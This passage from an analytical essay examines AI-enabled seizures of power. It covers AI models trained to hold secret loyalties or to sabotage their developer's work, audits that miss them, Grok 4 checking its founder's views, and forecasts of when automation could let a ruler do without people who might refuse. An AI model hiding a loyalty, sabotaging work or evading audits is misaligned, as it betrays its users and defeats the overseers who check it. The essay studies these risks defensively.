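No plot to bring about such a handover is known. The evidence that an AI can hide a loyalty comes from models that researchers deliberately altered to have one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that some of these models pass audits that only question the model from outside. But in one experiment, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checking the training data exposed the loyalty.

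In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI investigator could find hidden behaviour in 56 test models, some of which had secret geopolitical loyalties. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the best tool tested. These figures may overstate its ability, because it was told there was something to find and could make ten guesses.

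Human auditors seem to improve the results of automated audits considerably. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. Helped by an automated auditor, he classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught one saboteur. Its records contained clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost in summaries of about 2,100 test conversations. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that had. It does suggest that a company would lose a useful check if it replaced its human auditors with AI.

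A loyalty that passes through several generations has to escape detection each time. If every generation faced an independent audit with a 58% chance of detecting the loyalty, only about 1% of loyalties would survive five audits. With a 35.5% chance of detection, about 11% would survive. But the audits wouldn't be independent if they all used the same tools, because they might all miss the same loyalty. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

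Outsiders have found one case in which a widely used model deferred to its developer's founder and the developer had not disclosed it. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes how users noticed, shortly after xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, that the model looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its founder. The company had changed the model's instructions by 15 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Users caught this quickly because the model displayed its reasoning and searches, which someone trying to hide a loyalty would presumably conceal.

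Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives several reasons to think secrecy would be difficult. A loyalty has to benefit somebody, and Banerjee counts only about 25 people who most deserve suspicion, so auditors can test for loyalty to each of them. The plotter has to tell his AI researchers what he wants, and those messages leave a record. He will also want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, and whatever lets him check it might let others find it. Rival companies' models probably won't share the loyalty and could check each other's work. A single discovery can also expose the culprit and end his career.

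These are good reasons as long as somebody independent can read the records and run the tests. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to their best AI, for example by claiming that it makes them more productive. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable company to check its models.

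### What outsiders could still see

Building an automated force takes money, buildings and people, and all of these attract attention.

| Sign | Who would see it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budgets | Legislators, state auditors | A foreign threat |
| Headcount | Unions, recruiters, garrison towns | Savings, or a shortage of recruits |
| Procurement | Contractors, losing bidders | Modernisation |
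| Data centres | Power companies, neighbours, buyers of satellite images | Commercial demand |
| Factories | Suppliers, workers, foreign intelligence services | Exports, or a war |
| Departing staff | Colleagues, journalists, new employers | Better pay elsewhere |

Losing bidders may be the most useful of these witnesses, because they understand the technology and have a commercial reason to complain. Departing staff know more about what happens inside, but their employers may forbid them to talk about it.

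Governments have hidden the purpose of very large projects. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people in 1944, and few of them knew they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending noticed the project's cost but dropped its questions when the Secretary of War asked it to. Legislators were willing to trust the government during a world war, but a president whom many legislators already distrusted would find it harder to persuade them to stop asking questions in peacetime.

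The table also leaves out the most important change, which is in whose orders the machines follow. If the machines already exist, a software update could make that change without new spending, building or hiring. It is therefore easier for outsiders to estimate when an automated force is large enough to be dangerous than to tell whom it would obey.

### Signs that the window is closing

A useful measure would be the share of a country's armed force that can act without the consent of anyone outside the leader's circle. This can differ a lot from the share that is automated. Suppose one country has automated 60% of its force, but 40 officers in separate commands must agree before any large operation can begin. Another has automated only 12%, all of it under the president's office. If 10% of the force is enough to take the capital while the rest stand aside, the second country is in much more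 danger.

Legislators would also want to know how long the machines could keep working if their human staff stayed at home. An auditor could estimate this from repair records and stocks of spare parts.

The number of people who must approve an order means little if they approve everything. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and count how many both software and people miss. American airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. An inspectorate could include plainly unlawful orders in military exercises and record how many officers, or machines, refuse them. Such tests would probably make the check on orders look stronger than it is, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

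Human review can also be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If machines could surround a parliament in one hour, a review that slow wouldn't protect it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a country that had automated most of its army might still be safe if its legislature could ground the machines and call up trained soldiers within weeks. It would become less safe each year as the soldiers aged and the training schools closed.

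A plotter could also use all these figures to judge when he no longer needed anyone. A legislature might therefore keep the details confidential and publish only whether the force had stayed within agreed limits. Members of several parties would need to see the details, or the president's own party could hide a breach.

### Which case is most plausible

Automation that nobody intends as a seizure of power is the most plausible of these cases. It needs no conspiracy, and AI companies and armed forces have already begun automating. On its own, though, it doesn't put a small group in power. A leader would also have to notice how few people he still needed and then begin removing the remaining checks. Leaders have often removed checks by small legal steps, so this second stage is believable, although nobody has yet combined it with an automated army.

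People would probably notice what such a leader was doing, but he could realistically hope that they would notice at different times and disagree about what they had seen, as Venezuelans did.

A secret loyalty could deceive people more completely, but it has the weakest evidence, having appeared only in test models. The lack of known cases outside tests is only slightly reassuring, because a successful secret loyalty would stay hidden until somebody used it. A better reason for doubt is that a plotter would have to get a lot right, including keeping the loyalty hidden through repeated audits and several generations of AI. That reason would weaken if one company moved far ahead and its leaders replaced the people who check its models.

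## Forecasts of which roles last longest and how long the window stays open

Few forecasters, if any, have tried to estimate how long a would-be autocrat would keep needing people who could refuse. Forecasts do exist for related questions, such as when AI could replace AI researchers and how fast factories could produce robots. Readers have to infer the length of the window from those forecasts.

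*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* comes closest to a direct forecast. In it, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep running, repair themselves and multiply if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee, who writes about robotics and self-driving cars, puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

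An autocrat needs much less than this because he would still have living people to pay, threaten and trade with. The window could therefore close long before either date.

### How to measure the window

Nobody can forecast when a group will start trying to rule through AI, so it is easier to start the clock when AI first makes a seizure tempting. The clock stops when the slowest indispensable role reaches its support threshold, meaning that machines and willing helpers can supply the smallest share of that work the group must have. The length is then

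(latest date at which any indispensable role reaches its threshold) − (date at which a seizure first becomes tempting).

Suppose, using invented dates, that a seizure of power becomes tempting in 2029, and that the group can do without human engineers from 2030, soldiers from 2034 and repair crews from 2037. If the group only has to hold the capital for a week, it doesn't need repair crews, and the window lasts five years. If it has to hold the country, the window lasts eight years. The engineers' date doesn't affect either figure because the group needs soldiers for longer.

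Faster AI research could make the window longer. If better planning and hacking tools made seizing power tempting in 2027 but robots came no sooner, the two figures would rise to seven and ten years. A breakthrough shortens the window only if it speeds up the arrival of automation for the role that takes longest to automate by more than it speeds up the arrival of the temptation.

### Which roles last longest

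The table ranks roles by how long a ruler may need people to fill them, from shortest to longest. The order is a judgement. The middle column shows who could affect a quick seizure of power and who could only trouble the ruler later.

| Role | How soon a ruler would miss them | Why he might need them for longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | After a year or more | Opponents learn to fool the old models |
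| Officials | Days for a few, months for most | The law requires a person's signature |
| Engineers who run the systems | Hours or days | Nobody else knows the faults |
| Commanders | Hours | He doesn't trust machines to pass on orders |
| Soldiers and police | Hours | Robots can't search a house or make an arrest |
| Repair and supply workers | Days or weeks | Robots can't fix other robots |
| Power workers | Hours or days | Lines and plants are scattered and all different |
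| Chip workers | Years | Much of what they know isn't written down |

In most forecasts, AI takes over desk work before manual work. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to take over AI research before AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She describes three stages for any field. A field reaches adequacy when AI can produce something in it without humans, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left.

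A ruler facing a strike needs only adequacy, meaning AI systems that can keep the work going, even if they do it far worse than the people who walked out. Cotra thinks AI research hasn't reached adequacy yet, and that agents working alone would probably get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that it had, because no company would bother to hand its research to systems that could barely do it. A strike might be the first real test, and neither the ruler nor the strikers would know the result beforehand.

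How long a ruler will need officials is hard to forecast. Some forecasters think AI may be able to do all white-collar work by 2028, including the work of officials, but laws that require a person's signature would still apply. When a ruler can do without the last few officials may depend on when a court or legislature yields to the ruler.

Torges expects armies to automate from the bottom up, which would leave commanders until last, and drone forces seem to be following that order. Ground forces may automate in the opposite order, with soldiers lasting longest, because software can plan an operation well before a robot can climb stairs and handcuff someone.

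Cotra and Lee disagree most about the roles that would last longest. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

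This disagreement matters less for a seizure of power than for whether AI could survive without humans, because an autocrat could keep using the chips he already had. Power station workers could cut off his electricity the same night, but he could have soldiers there to coerce them by morning.

### When AI could replace AI researchers

The most dramatic recent forecasts concern the top row of the table. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation based on interviews with about 15 employees and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measured figure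 as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check the judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

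In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this being true by November at under 4%. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

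One of the simpler calculations behind this forecast extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up and gives mid-2028, though Lifland and colleagues note that these estimates may be too high. Cotra allows more time in her essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and thinks parity, which resembles the AI Futures Project's definition, could take another couple. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target rather than a forecast.

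The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines hadn't changed much. At that point the most bullish of them gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Their forecasts moved a long way in three months, largely because of one report, and could easily move again.

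METR's finding also covers the kind of work that suits AI best. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that on easy-to-check software tasks, an AI can keep testing its work and correcting its mistakes. On many other tasks, poor judgement holds it back, and it has trouble recognising its errors. A robot sent to arrest a minister would probably get only one attempt, so it couldn't rely on the repeated trials available to a coding agent.

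### How fast robots could arrive

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them between July and September, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *Global humanoid robot shipments pass 16,000 in 3Q26* (2026). Other counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and an industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total.

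Few of these humanoid robots do any of the work of a soldier or an electrician. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of shipments still went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, according to Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint: Global humanoid robot shipments up nearly 300% in first half of 2026*.

If robots suddenly became useful, factories would need months or years to expand production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant might take six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint. Today's supply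 would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any.

In their main scenario, demand for humanoid robots explodes at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the whole expansion, so production might exceed these figures if AI did that work better.

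Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot able to do an ordinary soldier's work goes into production at 10,000 a year, that output doubles every year, and that one army gets all the robots. The army would have 70,000 robots after three years and 150,000 after four, so it would pass 130,000, a tenth of a force of 1.3 million, during the fourth year. It would reach 1.3 million during the eighth. The table varies the growth rate and drops the assumption that one robot replaces one soldier.

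| Yearly growth in output | One machine per soldier: a tenth of the force | One per soldier: whole force | Three per soldier: a tenth | Three per soldier: whole force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up by half | Year 5 | Year 11 | Year 8 | Year 14 |
| Doubling | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
| Tripling | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 4 | Year 7 |

A ruler who needs to replace only a tenth of the force with machines, because the rest will stand aside, can do so three to six years earlier than one who must replace all of it. If replacing each soldier takes three times as many machines, he is delayed by only one to three years, because machine output is growing so fast.

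Breakdowns would also delay him only slightly. If output doubled yearly but every robot wore out after a year, he would have his first 130,000 working machines in year five instead of year four, and 1.3 million in year nine instead of year eight. But to keep that many working, he would then have to build another 1.3 million every year, so he could never do without the factories and the people in them.

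The count starts only when a good enough robot exists, and none did in 2026. Lee expects going from a first working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. That is close to the example's growth rate, since yearly doubling from 10,000 gives 100 million in year 14 and a billion in year 17. Even at Lee's pace, an army could have its first 130,000 robots within about four years of the start of production. He seems to expect a long wait overall mainly because of the prototype, which would need human-like hands and would also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair.

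Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025. A ruler who needed only drones would have no shortage of them, but drones can't go from room to room detaining people.

The length of the window varies widely with the assumptions. Suppose that a seizure becomes tempting in 2028, the robot goes into production in 2031 and output doubles yearly. Machines then make up a tenth of the army's force in 2034 and all of it in 2038, so the window is six years if it closes at a tenth and ten if it closes at full replacement. If production starts in 2029 and output triples yearly, the window is three or six years. If production starts in 2040 and output grows by half each year, it is 16 or 22 years. Most of the difference between the first and last cases comes from the date production starts, which is also the assumption with the least evidence.

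### Why the window might be short

People who expect a short window think AI will speed up robotics as it has sped up software. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines at an accelerating rate. They divide it into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and eventually factories build things atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week.

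Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, described a slower estimate on another Forethought podcast. He used economic tables showing what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a self-reproducing economy could grow if labour were free. He estimated that it would double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. That is the growth rate in the middle row of the table above, applied to the whole economy.

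Both figures describe an economy that has already automated physical work. Davidson and MacAskill's first phase still relies on human labour, so a ruler who wanted a robot army quickly might need more willing workers for a few years. According to Denain and Rivière, the robot maker Agility plans to employ 500 people at a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. At that ratio, making 130,000 in one year would take about 6,500 people, plus the suppliers' workers. Any of them could refuse, though a government could probably afford to pay 6,500 people very well.

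The autocrat's country makes a large difference. If the Chinese industry body is even roughly right about China's share of production, a Chinese ruler would already have most of the factories, while an American president would have to build them first. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

The clearest sign of a short window would be robots building other robots in factories with hardly any staff. Another sign would be humanoid robots moving from stage shows to warehouses and police stations and running there for months without a technician. For the engineers' role, Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and scored each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. High scores on all of them, including the tasks that are hard to check, would suggest that researchers were close to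 losing their leverage.

### Why it might be long

Lee mainly argues that machines in the physical world take longer to become widespread than people expect, even once the technology works. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company that runs them has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that engineering work, repairs and thin profits held it back. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

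Institutional procedures also take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the first American approval of a Covid vaccine. A key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If a government moves that slowly when thousands of people are dying, better AI alone won't get a robot infantry through budgets, tests and hearings quickly.

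However, an autocrat may not need robots to be as reliable as a taxi company does. If robots made 1,000 arrests a day and got 99% of them right, ten would go badly wrong every day. That would put a company out of business, but it might not trouble a ruler who wants people to be afraid. Lee's examples are therefore better evidence of when robots will be good enough to sell than of when they will be good enough for repression.

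Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, and Lee said he would shorten his if robots became cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects. A fall in METR's next estimate towards the earlier pace would suggest a longer wait for the roles at the top of the table. If robots keep selling mainly to entertainers and laboratories, soldiers and repair crews will probably also take longer to replace.

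### Whether it ever closes

A ruler may always need some people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot to do everything. Someone would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile, or crawl under a building to connect a cable. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She thinks that number could fall to thousands, but Lee thinks the remaining jobs are too scattered for that.

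A ruler may still need human workers even when those workers can't easily refuse. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots can do all the work, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. These workers would need no expertise, so almost anyone could replace them, and the system could detect attempts to organise a strike. Millions of them could still bring a ruler down if they all stopped work at once, but a single worker or town could not.

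Skilled people would be harder to replace, but Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of humans, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She is describing a takeover by AI, but a human ruler could also rely on coerced people or defectors, and could house a few hundred technicians and their families in one guarded compound.

Cotra wants someone to map how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain today's AI systems, and to track how the number of people changes. The same count for an army's repair depots and power supply would help settle whether the window closes. A ruler would still depend on people who could refuse if the number of people stopped falling while robots kept improving, and the remaining jobs took years to learn. If those jobs took only an afternoon to learn, he might have nothing to fear from the people doing them,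 even if there were millions.
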